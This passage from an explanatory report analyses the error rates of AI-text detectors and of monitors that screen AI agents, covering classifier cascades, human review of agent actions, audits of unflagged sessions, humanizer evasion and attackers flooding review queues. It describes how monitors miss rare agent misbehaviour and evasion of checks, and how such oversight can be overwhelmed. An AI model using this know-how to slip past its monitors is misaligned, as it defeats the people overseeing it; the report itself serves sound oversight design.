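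A stronger second-stage model can do better. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested a cascade that looks for text planted in legal contracts to manipulate an AI reviewer. The smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrongly flagged 80% of contracts containing a harmless instruction addressed to machines. When the larger Claude Opus 4.8 checked Haiku's flags, the false-positive rate on these contracts fell to zero with no loss of recall, and the cascade cost less than a sixth as much as using Opus alone. The test used 60 contracts, so by the rule of three the cascade's true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 5%.

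A second detector is a weak second-stage check on a student essay because detectors can make the same errors. Asking the student to explain the essay's argument gives the university information that is not in the text.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic runs a cascade on conversations with Claude to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It looks for misuse by people rather than misbehaviour by agents, but like an agent monitor, it must find something very rare in a huge volume of traffic.

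Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how it works:

1. A linear probe checks every exchange while Claude is writing. It calculates a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, which the computer has already produced, so it costs almost nothing. It averages its scores over neighbouring words so that a single odd word is unlikely to cause a flag.
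2. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads both the user's request and the answer.
3. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45, and refuses if the result is too high.

A very high score from the probe can therefore outweigh a fairly low one from the second-stage classifier. This keeps some true flags that would be dropped if both had to agree, but it also keeps some false ones.

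Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. In a million queries, that would be about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the figure also includes correct refusals. The overall rate and the rate on harmless queries should be close, since real requests for weapons are presumably very rare.

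Anthropic compares this with 0.38% for its earlier system, a drop of 87%. The older figure comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which reports it as an increase in refusals. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the earlier design and ran it on production traffic, it refused 0.073% of it. The table compares four designs they tested.

| Design | Computing cost (rebuilt system = 100) | Queries refused | Serious weaknesses found by hired attackers |
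|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier on the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

Against the rebuilt system, refusals fell by about a third. The final design actually refuses slightly more than the two designs before it, and its clearest advantage is cost. If *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of the two stages per item and *q* is the share that the first stage escalates, the average cost is

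*c*₁ + *q* × *c*₂.

In the cascade of two classifiers, the first uses a third as much compute as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic to it. The cascade therefore uses 43% (0.33 + 0.10) of the compute needed to run the second classifier on all traffic, and the first stage accounts for three-quarters of that. Replacing the first classifier with a probe that uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic reduces the total from 43% to about 5.5%, the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

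The evidence that the final design also misses less is weaker. At the rebuilt system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have exposed about four serious weaknesses, with about a 12% chance of exposing one or none. Nobody can calculate the miss rate on real traffic from these tests either.

Cunningham and colleagues examined whether the stages make the same errors. On a collection of attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. This suggests that the stages miss different harmful requests, but it doesn't show whether they wrongly flag the same harmless ones.

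### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of cascade at Google DeepMind, which looks for requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe with two thresholds clears queries that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one, and sends the uncertain ones in between to a larger model.

With this design, the larger model can add flags as well as remove them, so the cascade can catch more attacks than the probe would with a single threshold. However, inputs that score above the upper threshold get no second check, so any false flags among them remain.

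The table gives error rates for the main probe and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the larger model, when each works alone.

| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False positives, very long ordinary prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| False positives, harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses, short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses, attacks spread over several turns | 26% | 14% |
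| Misses, attacks in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |

The probe is better on some kinds of query and Flash on others, so combining them might work better than using either alone. Kramár and colleagues compared them using a weighted error that counts the false positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the miss rate. The probe's error was 2.6% and Flash's was 2.0%. The cascade's error was lower than both when it sent about 8% of queries to Flash, but the margins of error overlap, so the cascade may be no more accurate than Flash alone.

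The cascade's cost saving is more certain. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash, so nearly all of the cascade's cost comes from the queries the probe passes to Flash. Passing on 8% of all queries would cost about a twelfth as much as checking every query with Flash. Kramár and colleagues also report a lower error rate than Flash's at about a fiftieth of the cost, presumably at a setting that passes on fewer queries.

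These rates come from test sets. Google has used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues give no false positive rate for live traffic. At the probe's test rate of 0.7%, a million ordinary prompts would produce 7,000 false flags. Comparing that with Claude's 500 refusals would be unfair, because requests for help with hacking resemble everyday programming questions much more closely than requests for nerve gas resemble homework.

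### How many reviewers it takes

Many operators want a person to make the final decision. If a monitor produces 10,000 flags a day and each takes ten minutes to review, review takes about 1,667 hours a day, or 208 eight-hour shifts. If reviewers spend two hours of each shift on breaks, meetings and training, the number rises to 278 shifts. Covering all seven days of the week would take about 390 full-time staff working five days each.

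The hypothetical company described earlier, with 80 true flags among about 10,000, would face this workload if it checked 10 million agent sessions every day. A reviewer would get through 48 flags per shift and see a real case about once every two and a half shifts.

Suppose the company added an automatic second stage, as good as auto mode's, before human review. It would pass on about 470 false flags and 71 true ones, which would take reviewers 11 shifts to check instead of 208. About 13% of those flags would be real, so a reviewer would see around six real cases per shift. Reviewers would not see the other 9 of the 80 real cases.

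### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Human reviewers are also less reliable than assumed in these calculations. In a 2026 experiment commissioned by Anthropic, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks with an agent and approved or refused its actions. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command that would not run even if approved.

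The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped a command, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Auto mode blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Auto mode allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

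If either auto mode or a tester could stop a command, they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. If both had to object, they would have stopped 137. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed. That gap is too large to be chance, so the commands auto mode missed were also harder for people to spot.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the likely cause, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous commands at random, and testers who approved everything quickly may have reached 50 requests more often.

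Anthropic sells the product that did better in this comparison, although an outside research vendor recruited the testers and recorded their answers. The testers worked in a practice environment, where deleting a database would do them no harm, and developers would probably take more care with their own code. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Real users also refuse very few requests. The true figure for developers may well be higher than 13.6%, but it would have to be several times higher to match the monitor's.

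The experiment also measured only one kind of error, so a monitor that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic gives no false positive rate for either side. Auto mode's 0.4% false positive rate on harmless actions makes it unlikely that it blocked commands indiscriminately, but that rate comes from a separate test of an earlier version.

These testers reviewed every risky action, and nearly all of the actions were harmless. A person who reviews only the actions a monitor has flagged has an easier job, because a much larger share of them are harmful.

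### Why people miss rare things

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for targets in simulated baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, later experiments have found the effect in searches for road hazards, skin lesions and cancers in mammograms.

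The effect can be much larger for very rare targets. Mitroff and Biggs studied millions of searches in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The 80 true flags make up 0.8% of the hypothetical company's queue, and any particular type of misbehaviour would be rarer still.

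People who seldom find anything miss targets partly because they learn to answer "nothing there" quickly. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many misses are slips, which people can fix if they are allowed to change their answer. But Chen and Howe (2016) note in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that neither letting people correct their answers nor imposing a delay solved the problem in harder searches.

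People also demand stronger evidence when targets are rare. This is sensible if they want to make as few errors as possible, because the threshold that minimises errors rises as targets become rarer. But it does harm when missing a target is much worse than raising a false alarm, as in a search for bombs or sabotage.

These experiments used pictures, and reading an agent's commands is a different task. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers suggests something similar may happen with text, but Anthropic's experiment didn't vary how common the dangerous commands were.

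### Alerts that people ignore

Reviewers may also stop reading alerts properly, a problem known as alert fatigue. Hospitals have studied it for decades because prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and drug interactions. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Jessica Ancker and colleagues reported in 2017 that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one in the same visit.

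A high override rate does not by itself show that doctors are careless, because if 90% of alerts are false, a perfect doctor would override 90% of them. But when Karen Nanji and colleagues checked a sample of overrides in 2014, they judged only about half appropriate, so doctors were also ignoring many useful warnings.

Security teams also sometimes dismiss correct alerts. In 2013, software correctly alerted staff at the American retailer Target to malicious programs on its network. The staff reviewed the alerts and decided that they needed no immediate action, and thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards.

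When reviewers ignore some flags, the system's recall is the monitor's recall multiplied by the share of true flags they act on. If a monitor has 90% recall and reviewers dismiss half of its true flags, the system's recall is 45%. Lowering the monitor's threshold could then reduce the system's recall if the extra false flags lead reviewers to dismiss a larger share of the true ones.

### Planted test cases

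One remedy is to mix known cases into the reviewers' work, as many airports already do. Their X-ray machines sometimes add a picture of a gun or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, and display a message that it was a test if the screener spots it. Screeners whose scores fall too low have to retrain.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted cases also help people find the real ones. Students searched for rare letters among similar shapes. In one experiment with 32 students, planting extra targets raised the share of real targets they found from 68% to 76%, with no significant rise in false alarms. The benefit seemed to come from making targets feel more common, not from feedback.

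The students improved mainly at finding the kind of target the researchers had planted. In another experiment, students searched for two letters, and when every planted target was the same letter, they got no better at finding the other one. A company that plants only examples of deleted files may therefore not make its reviewers any better at noticing stolen passwords.

Other studies found that planted cases also increased false alarms. Chen and Howe compared planted cases with the system used in Victoria, Australia, where two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. The planted cases raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of two experiments, volunteers found more targets but also raised more false alarms, so they had probably just become more willing to report a target. Only 14 people did the initial searching, so the experiment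 could have missed a small real improvement. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies and only bursts of common targets worked, but these also increased false alarms.

Because a false alarm can lead to an accusation, a university that tests its reviewers should plant essays known to be written by people as well as AI-written ones, and count how often reviewers mistake each kind for the other.

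Planted cases are useful for measuring reviewers' attention, even if they don't improve it. If reviewers catch 150 of 200 planted cases, their recall is about 75%, with a plausible range of 69% to 81%. This estimate applies to real cases only if the planted ones are about as hard to spot.

### A second reader who works blind

Another remedy is to have two people judge each case without seeing each other's verdict. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of real cases, and either one can flag a case. If their errors are independent, together they miss 9%. If the second reviewer misses 70% of the cases the first one missed, together they miss 21%.

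The higher figure may be closer to the truth for rare targets. Chen and Howe cite Wolfe's finding that when one searcher misses a target, the other tends to miss it too. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. One study found that a second searcher reduced the low-prevalence effect, and another found that it did not.

Requiring two readers to agree before anything happens to the person can also reduce false flags, but only if the second reader forms an independent opinion. In the Adelphi case, the student got no independent second review because the professor and the integrity office each relied on the other's judgement.

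A reviewer who knows that a detector gave an essay a score of 98% will also struggle to read it with an open mind. The university could ask the second reader to judge the student's explanation and earlier work before seeing the score. Mixing in some unflagged essays would stop the reader from assuming every essay in the pile is suspect.

Reading every flag twice would raise the 208 shifts to at least 416. Few companies could afford that, so a second reading makes most sense for the few cases that might lead to a serious penalty.

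### Which flags to read first

If there are too few reviewers for all the flags, they should start with those where their time is likely to prevent the most harm. A simple ranking uses

probability that the flag is correct × harm that a review could prevent / minutes needed.

Suppose the hypothetical company sorts its 10,080 flags this way, and the scores are informative enough to give the distribution below.

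| Position in the queue | Flags | Real cases | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 500 | 40 | 8% |
| Middle | 1,500 | 25 | 1.7% |
| Bottom | 8,080 | 15 | 0.2% |

Reading the top 2,000 flags would find up to 65 of the 80 real cases with a fifth of the work. Reading the rest would take another 168 shifts and find at most 15 more, and reviewers would probably miss some of those because they are so rare.

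When reviewers work down a ranked queue, nobody checks the bottom. If the monitor gives a new kind of misbehaviour a low score, reviewers may never see an example, and then the company can't correct the scores. Reviewers should therefore also read a random sample of low-scoring cases, mixed in with the others so that they don't know which is which.

How a company words the question also matters. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which the low-prevalence effect disappeared when people chose the item that looked most like the target instead of saying whether a target was present. The effect returned when other researchers followed that choice with a yes-or-no question about the chosen item. Asking reviewers to pick the most suspicious session in a batch might therefore help them notice problems, but someone still has to decide whether that session is bad enough to act on.

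### Auditing what nobody flagged

Reviewing flags more carefully can't reveal what the monitor missed. Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. If only people who test positive get a biopsy, the test seems to miss almost nothing. Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with manual approval has this limitation because it covered only flagged sessions.

To estimate misses, an operator has to check a random sample of unflagged items. If reviewers check *n* of *N* unflagged items and find *k* bad ones, the estimated number of misses is

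*N* × *k* / *n*.

In the version of the hypothetical company where 1.9% of 10 million sessions contain serious evasion of checks, the monitor flags about 152,000 of the bad sessions and leaves about 9.84 million sessions unflagged. If reviewers check 3,000 of the unflagged sessions at random and find 12 bad ones, the monitor has missed about 39,000. Its recall is then about 79%, with a plausible range of 69% to 88%. At ten minutes per session, the audit takes about 63 shifts.

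Randomly auditing unflagged sessions is a poor way to find missed misbehaviour when it is very rare. If 100 of 10 million sessions are bad and the monitor catches 80, a random audit of 10,000 unflagged sessions has about a 2% chance of including any of the other 20. If the audit found none, the rule of three would still put the 95% upper limit at about 3,000 misses.

An operator can find more misses with the same effort by checking more of the items that were nearly flagged. In auto mode's million actions, the first stage clears 66 dangerous actions among about 914,000, or 1 in 14,000. The second stage clears 104 among about 81,000, or 1 in 780. Reviewers would therefore find about 18 times as many misses per hour among actions cleared by the second stage as among those cleared by the first. The operator must estimate the misses in each group separately and then add them, or the total will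 be far too high.

Some of the audit must still cover the items with the lowest scores. It will seldom find misbehaviour there, but any it does find is a miss that the low score gave no reason to suspect. The company can also plant cases of misbehaviour it already understands and check how the monitor scores them.

Auditors miss rare cases too. If they catch only 75% of planted cases, there were probably about 16 bad sessions rather than the 12 they found, which lowers the monitor's estimated recall from 79% to about 74%.

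A university can't use this method in the same way, because reading an unflagged essay rarely shows who wrote it. It could invite a random sample of students to discuss their essays, flagged or not, which would at least show how many can't explain their own work. An AI company can usually see what an agent did, but the audit requires reading the sessions of customers who aren't suspected of anything. The company would need their permission, and those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

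## How evasion changes the error costs

Most of the recall figures so far come from tests where nobody tried to hide the AI text. In practice, people who expect a check can prepare for it. A student can run an AI-written essay through a humanizer, a program that rewrites text so that detectors classify it as human. This lowers the detector's recall without changing its false positive rate, but honest students also end up worse off.

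### Fewer correct flags

Suppose a university runs a detector on 10,000 papers, and AI wrote 1,000 of them. The first three rows of the table show how the detector's results change as students learn to evade it and the university then loosens the threshold to catch more AI-written papers. The last row shows the results if most students stop using AI instead.

| | AI papers | Recall | False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
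|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before evasion | 1,000 | 95% | 0.5% | 950 | 45 | 4.5% |
| After evasion | 1,000 | 35% | 0.5% | 350 | 45 | 11% |
| Looser threshold | 1,000 | 55% | 3% | 550 | 270 | 33% |
| Deterrence instead | 200 | 95% | 0.5% | 190 | 49 | 21% |

Evasion leaves the number of false flags at 45 but makes a flagged paper 2.5 times as likely to be honest work. A disciplinary panel that learned to trust flags in the first year would now be wrong far more often. The university catches about 21 AI papers for each false flag before evasion, 8 after it, and 2 once it loosens the threshold.

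The looser threshold catches 200 more AI papers and wrongly flags 225 more human ones, so it reduces total harm only if missing an AI paper is at least 1.1 times as bad as wrongly flagging a human one. That may be true if a flag leads to a conversation, but it is unlikely to be true if a flag leads to a hearing.

Evasion also changes who gets caught. A recall of 35% could mean that two-thirds of the students who use AI also use a humanizer that cuts their risk of a flag to 5%, while the rest still face a risk of 95%. Out of 1,000 AI-written papers, the detector would then catch about 317 by students who didn't use a humanizer and only 33 by students who did.

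Deterrence also raises the share of flags that are false, from 4.5% to 21%, but the number of false flags barely changes and the number of missed AI papers falls from 50 to 10.

The university can't tell evasion from deterrence by counting flags, because the total drops sharply either way. If it applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to the 395 flags after evasion and still assumed 95% recall, it would estimate that AI wrote 3.7% of the papers. It would conclude that AI use had fallen by almost two-thirds, even though it hadn't fallen.

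### Humanizers against current detectors

How often a detector misses humanized text depends heavily on the humanizer and the version of the detector. In 2025 Jabarian and Imas ran their AI passages through a humanizer called StealthGPT. Pangram missed at most 5% of the rewritten passages in any genre, while Originality.ai missed 2% to 21% and GPTZero missed 26% to 77%, depending on the genre. In the same month, Pangram (2025) published its own results for 20 humanizers and paraphrasing tools. Its highest miss rate was 9.7%, for a tool called Undetectable AI.

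In 2026 Karr and colleagues used version 11 of Undetectable AI on the abstracts that Gemini had written or rewritten for them. The ranges in the table cover their two sets of abstracts, from 2013 to 2015 and from 2023 to 2025.

| | Pangram 3.2 | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Human abstracts wrongly flagged (2013 to 2015) | 0% | 0% |
| AI abstracts missed before humanizing | 13.5–19.4% | 38.4–44.2% |
| AI abstracts missed after humanizing | 96.6–98.5% | 96.0–96.1% |

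The two detectors' scores had mostly agreed but became almost unrelated, so comparing them would no longer have helped. The abstracts were only about 180 words long before humanizing, and Karr and colleagues did not check whether humanizing preserved their meaning.

A very low false positive rate protects honest students even when evasion happens on this scale. Suppose every AI user in the 10,000-paper example used such a humanizer, and Pangram caught 3% of them while keeping to its advertised false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. It would produce about 30 true flags and one false one. Nearly all the flags would be correct, but the detector would miss 97% of the AI users.

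Vendors respond to evasion by retraining their detectors. According to Pangram, version 3.3 caught twice as many humanized texts as version 3.2, with no overall rise in false positives. In its model card (Pangram, 2026), the company also reports that false positives on non-native English writing fell. But it gives no starting figure for the humanized texts, so "twice as many" could mean a rise from 2% to 4% or from 45% to 90%.

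The figures for Pangram 4, which followed in July 2026, are more complete. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a miss rate of 0.34% alongside the claimed false positive rate of 0.0041%. According to eesel AI, the previous version missed 1.99% of English AI text and made about 14 times as many false positives. Pangram 4 also caught 98.8% of texts from 13 commercial humanizers, but there is no matching figure for the older version.

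In a separate test, *IdeaLens* (2026) found a somewhat lower catch rate for humanized text. Pangram 4 caught 94.9% of 3,592 humanized AI texts in one benchmark and all of the unaltered ones. It flagged none of 10,000 web pages from April 2019, which puts the upper bound on its false positive rate for such pages at 0.03%. Retraining therefore seems to have restored most of the lost recall without adding false positives on ordinary human writing.

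Catching the remainder can mean accepting more false positives. Pangram says several of its internal models detect humanized text almost perfectly, but it does not release them because they wrongly flag more human text. In *DAMAGE* (2025), the company's researchers trained a humanizer to beat their own detector. The detector still caught 93.2% of the humanizer's output at its default threshold, and all of it at a threshold with a 5% false positive rate. In the 10,000-paper example, a 5% false positive rate would wrongly flag 450 honest papers, and 31% of all flags would be false.

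The newest results suggest that neither humanizers nor detectors have clearly won. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) analyses an October 2026 leaderboard that tests 11 commercial humanizers against seven commercial detectors. On a scale where 1 means certainly human, the detectors' average score ranged from 0.13 to 0.96 depending on the humanizer. The lowest score went to Undetectable AI, which had thoroughly beaten Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero in the earlier test. Retrained detectors are a likely reason for its worse result, although the texts and settings also differed. The leaderboard has no matching human texts, so a detector that flagged everything would look perfect on it.

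Humanizers also damage the text. Wang and colleagues found that each of the 11 tools changed or dropped a number, a name or a quoted phrase in at least 35% of the documents that contained one. Most of the changes were to quoted phrases, but ten of the tools altered a number or name in at least a fifth of documents. A teacher can mark a wrong date or an altered quotation as an error without proving who wrote the essay.

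AI agents can become harder to check as well, since OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor in some adversarial tests.

### Is detection bound to fail?

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, argued that detection must become less reliable as AI text approaches human text. Their argument uses TV, the total variation distance between the two, which runs from 0 to 1. For any detector at any threshold,

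recall ≤ false positive rate + TV.

Recall also can't exceed 1. Averaging the resulting limit over all false positive rates from 0 to 1 gives a limit on the area under the ROC curve:

area ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.2, no detector can have an area under the ROC curve above 0.68. For a detector to catch 90% of AI text while wrongly flagging only 1% of human text, TV must be at least 0.89.

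The mathematics holds for any two sources of text, but the assumption that better language models reduce the total variation distance (TV) is disputed. Sadasivan and colleagues supported it with experiments on artificial text and on four sizes of GPT-2, where larger models came closer to the text they imitated. They could only approximate TV for real text, because there are far too many possible texts to measure it directly. They also pointed out that someone could train a model to imitate a particular group of people.

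Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that a detector can use more text, such as many posts from one social media account. If the posts are independent and all come from the same source, the total variation distance (TV) for the whole collection approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of posts grows, however small it is for a single post.

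Suppose a phrase appears in 55% of AI sentences and 45% of human ones, and nothing else distinguishes them. The total variation distance (TV) for one sentence is then 0.1, and a verdict based on one sentence is only slightly better than a guess. At a 1% false positive rate, a detector that counted the phrase could catch about 37% of AI texts with 100 sentences and about 95% with 400. The amount of text needed grows with 1/TV², so halving TV roughly quadruples it. By this argument, detection becomes impossible only if the distributions of AI and human text are identical.

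The reply is less reassuring for an individual student, who may write one essay and have AI write the next, so that the essays don't share a source. More essays also don't help an honest student whose usual style resembles AI text, because they all share that style.

Current results are evidence against the assumption that AI text is converging on human text, at least for text that nobody has disguised. In a test by Desai and colleagues on documents averaging 751 words, Pangram 4.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the AI texts with almost no false positives. By the limit on recall, TV for such texts is therefore at least about 0.97. According to eesel AI, Pangram also found no meaningful link between a model's release date and how easy its text is to detect.

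Progress in AI has helped the detectors too. In a smaller test by Desai and colleagues, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, correctly judged who wrote a text's prose 55% of the time, while Claude Fable 5.2 was correct 94% of the time.

Evidence from humanizers is harder to interpret. A detector that works proves that TV is large, but one that fails doesn't prove that TV is small, because a better detector may exist. The near-total failure of Pangram 3.2 on humanized abstracts therefore didn't show that the text was undetectable. One finding in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) does favour the pessimists. GPTZero and Pangram often mistook text for human writing when it came from models without instruction tuning, the training that turns a model into an assistant. The detectors may therefore be picking up traces of that training, which developers could change.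 Imitation is also a threat, and got about a tenth of passages past the two detectors in Epoch AI's test.

The reply's claim about length also has some support, but more text helps only if the detector can recognise the evidence that remains after humanizing. In the StealthGPT test, Pangram missed up to 5% of the humanized Amazon reviews, which were about 80 words long before humanizing, and none of the novel excerpts, which were about 1,000. GPTZero missed up to 77% of the same novel excerpts.

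### How honest writers adapt

People who have done nothing wrong also change their behaviour, like the ghostwriter who now leaves out commas to look human. In a study by Karr and colleagues, Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts that AI had polished, but fewer than 4% of all the AI versions after humanizing. A student whose university allows AI editing may therefore feel safer using a humanizer, as cheats do, because it could prevent an unfair accusation.

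This defence may not last, because a retrained detector may well recognise the humanized text, and a panel could then treat the use of a humanizer as proof of intent to cheat. A student who humanizes an essay they wrote unaided is in an even worse position, because software has now rewritten their words and a later flag would be technically correct.

Other edits can directly raise the risk of a false flag. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) made the same changes to human and AI texts and scored both with nine open detectors, each set to flag 1% of unedited human texts. The detector RADAR flagged 37% of the human documents in one collection after they were translated into another language and back. Invisible characters, which can slip in when a person copies text, made another detector flag 62% of human documents. Swapping words for synonyms lowered the false-flag rate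 to at most 0.3% for the detectors that rely on word probabilities.

Those rates don't apply to commercial detectors. But a writer who edits to avoid being flagged usually can't know whether an edit will raise or lower the score.

Looking for signs of humanizing can also produce false positives. Pangram lists strange synonyms, such as "bosom peril" for breast cancer, as a clue that a text has been through a humanizer, but warns that people writing in a second language make similar mistakes. An instructor who searches essays for these phrases could wrongly suspect language learners.

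Staying anonymous is another reason for some writers to let AI rewrite their words. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 could name who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from the text alone. A reviewer who has AI rephrase a review to hide their identity makes a detector more likely to flag it.

Many writers keep records instead. Karr and colleagues advise institutions to weigh drafts, revision histories and the author's explanation alongside any score. Pangram offers a Google Docs tool that shows whether someone typed or pasted a text. Record-keeping takes time that error rates don't include. If each of the 9,000 honest papers in the example takes ten extra minutes, students spend 1,500 hours guarding against 45 false flags, or about 33 hours per flag.

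### False positives caused on purpose

A watermark detector's calculated false positive rate covers only chance matches, so even a one-in-a-billion rate gives no protection against forgery. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that an attacker can learn enough about one text watermark from a model's output to help a person write text that carries it. The detector's area under the ROC curve fell from 0.998 to 0.013, meaning it almost always scored the forged text higher than real AI text. A forger could discredit an honest writer, or make it look as if a company's model had produced something offensive.

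Detectors that compare a text with a log of everything a model has written have a similar weakness. If a malicious accuser gets the model to rephrase a student's essay, the log will contain a close match, and the student will appear to have copied it. In joint work, one person's passage can cause a detector to flag the whole text. A panel should therefore ask who else could have caused a flag, as well as whether the detector made a mistake.

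An attacker can also flood reviewers with harmless items that look suspicious. The hypothetical company with 10 million agent sessions had 10,080 flags, of which 80 were correct. Suppose an attacker adds 10,000 harmless sessions that trigger the monitor, and reviewers have time for only 10,080 flags. If they pick flags at random, they will see about 40 of the 80 real cases.

An attacker can fill the monitor's queue without changing its false positive rate on ordinary sessions, so a routine test would show nothing wrong. Raising the threshold to shorten the queue could let more real misbehaviour through, which may be what the attacker wants. Limiting how much of the queue a single account can fill is usually safer, although an attacker with many accounts can get around that.

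### Remeasuring the error rates

Operators can't stop people from adapting, but they can find out when the old error rates no longer apply if they have a held-out test set, meaning texts of known origin that nobody has used to train or tune the detector. The set should include AI texts that have been through current humanizers. It should also keep older texts that once got past the detector, in case an update brings back an old weakness. OpenAI does something similar with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. It tests new models on jailbreaks it found earlier and searches for new ones.

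The human texts in a test set need the same edits as the AI texts. When Shill and Nandi added invisible characters only to the AI texts, one weak detector's area under the ROC curve rose from 0.75 to 0.996. When the human texts contained the characters too, the area fell to 0.58, because the detector had mostly reacted to the characters, and it flagged 98% of human texts. Removing the characters before scoring brought that rate back to 1%, so operators should do this for every text.

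Jabarian and Imas recommend routine public audits, like stress tests for banks, so that users can reset thresholds before abuse becomes widespread. A fixed schedule may not be enough because, as Epoch AI points out, vendors can update a detector without notice. An operator should record which version of the detector produced each result and repeat the test when the version changes.

A small monthly test would be enough to detect a fall in recall. Of 50 newly humanized papers, a detector with 95% recall would catch about 47, and one with 35% recall would catch about 17. Detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 0.5% to 1% takes a much larger sample. On 1,000 human-written papers, the rise would mean 10 flags instead of 5, which could easily be chance, while on 5,000 papers it would mean 50 instead of 25. At the price Desai and colleagues give for Pangram 4.1, checking 5,000 documents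 of average length would cost about $1,900.

Old essays can make up most of the set of human-written texts, since a university can rescore them with each new version of the detector. But honest students may write differently now, partly because of the detectors, so some of the texts should be recent, such as essays that students wrote under supervision.

An operator should change the threshold only based on fresh data, and should measure the result on texts not used to choose it. Shill and Nandi set their thresholds on half of the human-written documents and measured false positives on the other half. The false positive rates were 1.1% and 0.9% in their two collections, close to the 1% target.

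Wang and colleagues set their detection threshold using the test texts, and warn that their results don't show how a detector would perform in use. At a threshold tuned to flag 5% of the human originals, a general-purpose model called Jev caught 57% of humanized texts. At the ordinary threshold of 0.5 it caught 80%, but it also flagged 24% of the human originals.

Lowering a detector's threshold may not catch many more of the AI texts that evade it. After the newer AI abstracts were humanized, Pangram's average score for them was only 0.03 to 0.04, so lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 would have caught few of them. Lowering the threshold can also sharply increase false positives, as in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, where GPTZero's rose tenfold.

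A university that gets a better detector may want to recheck old papers. A humanized essay doesn't change after submission, so rechecking would catch some students who had escaped and might deter others. It would also expose every honest paper to another chance of being falsely flagged. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, rechecking the 9,000 honest papers would produce about 45 false flags, many of them on papers that had passed the first time. Some of the students who wrote them might no longer have drafts to show that the work was theirs.
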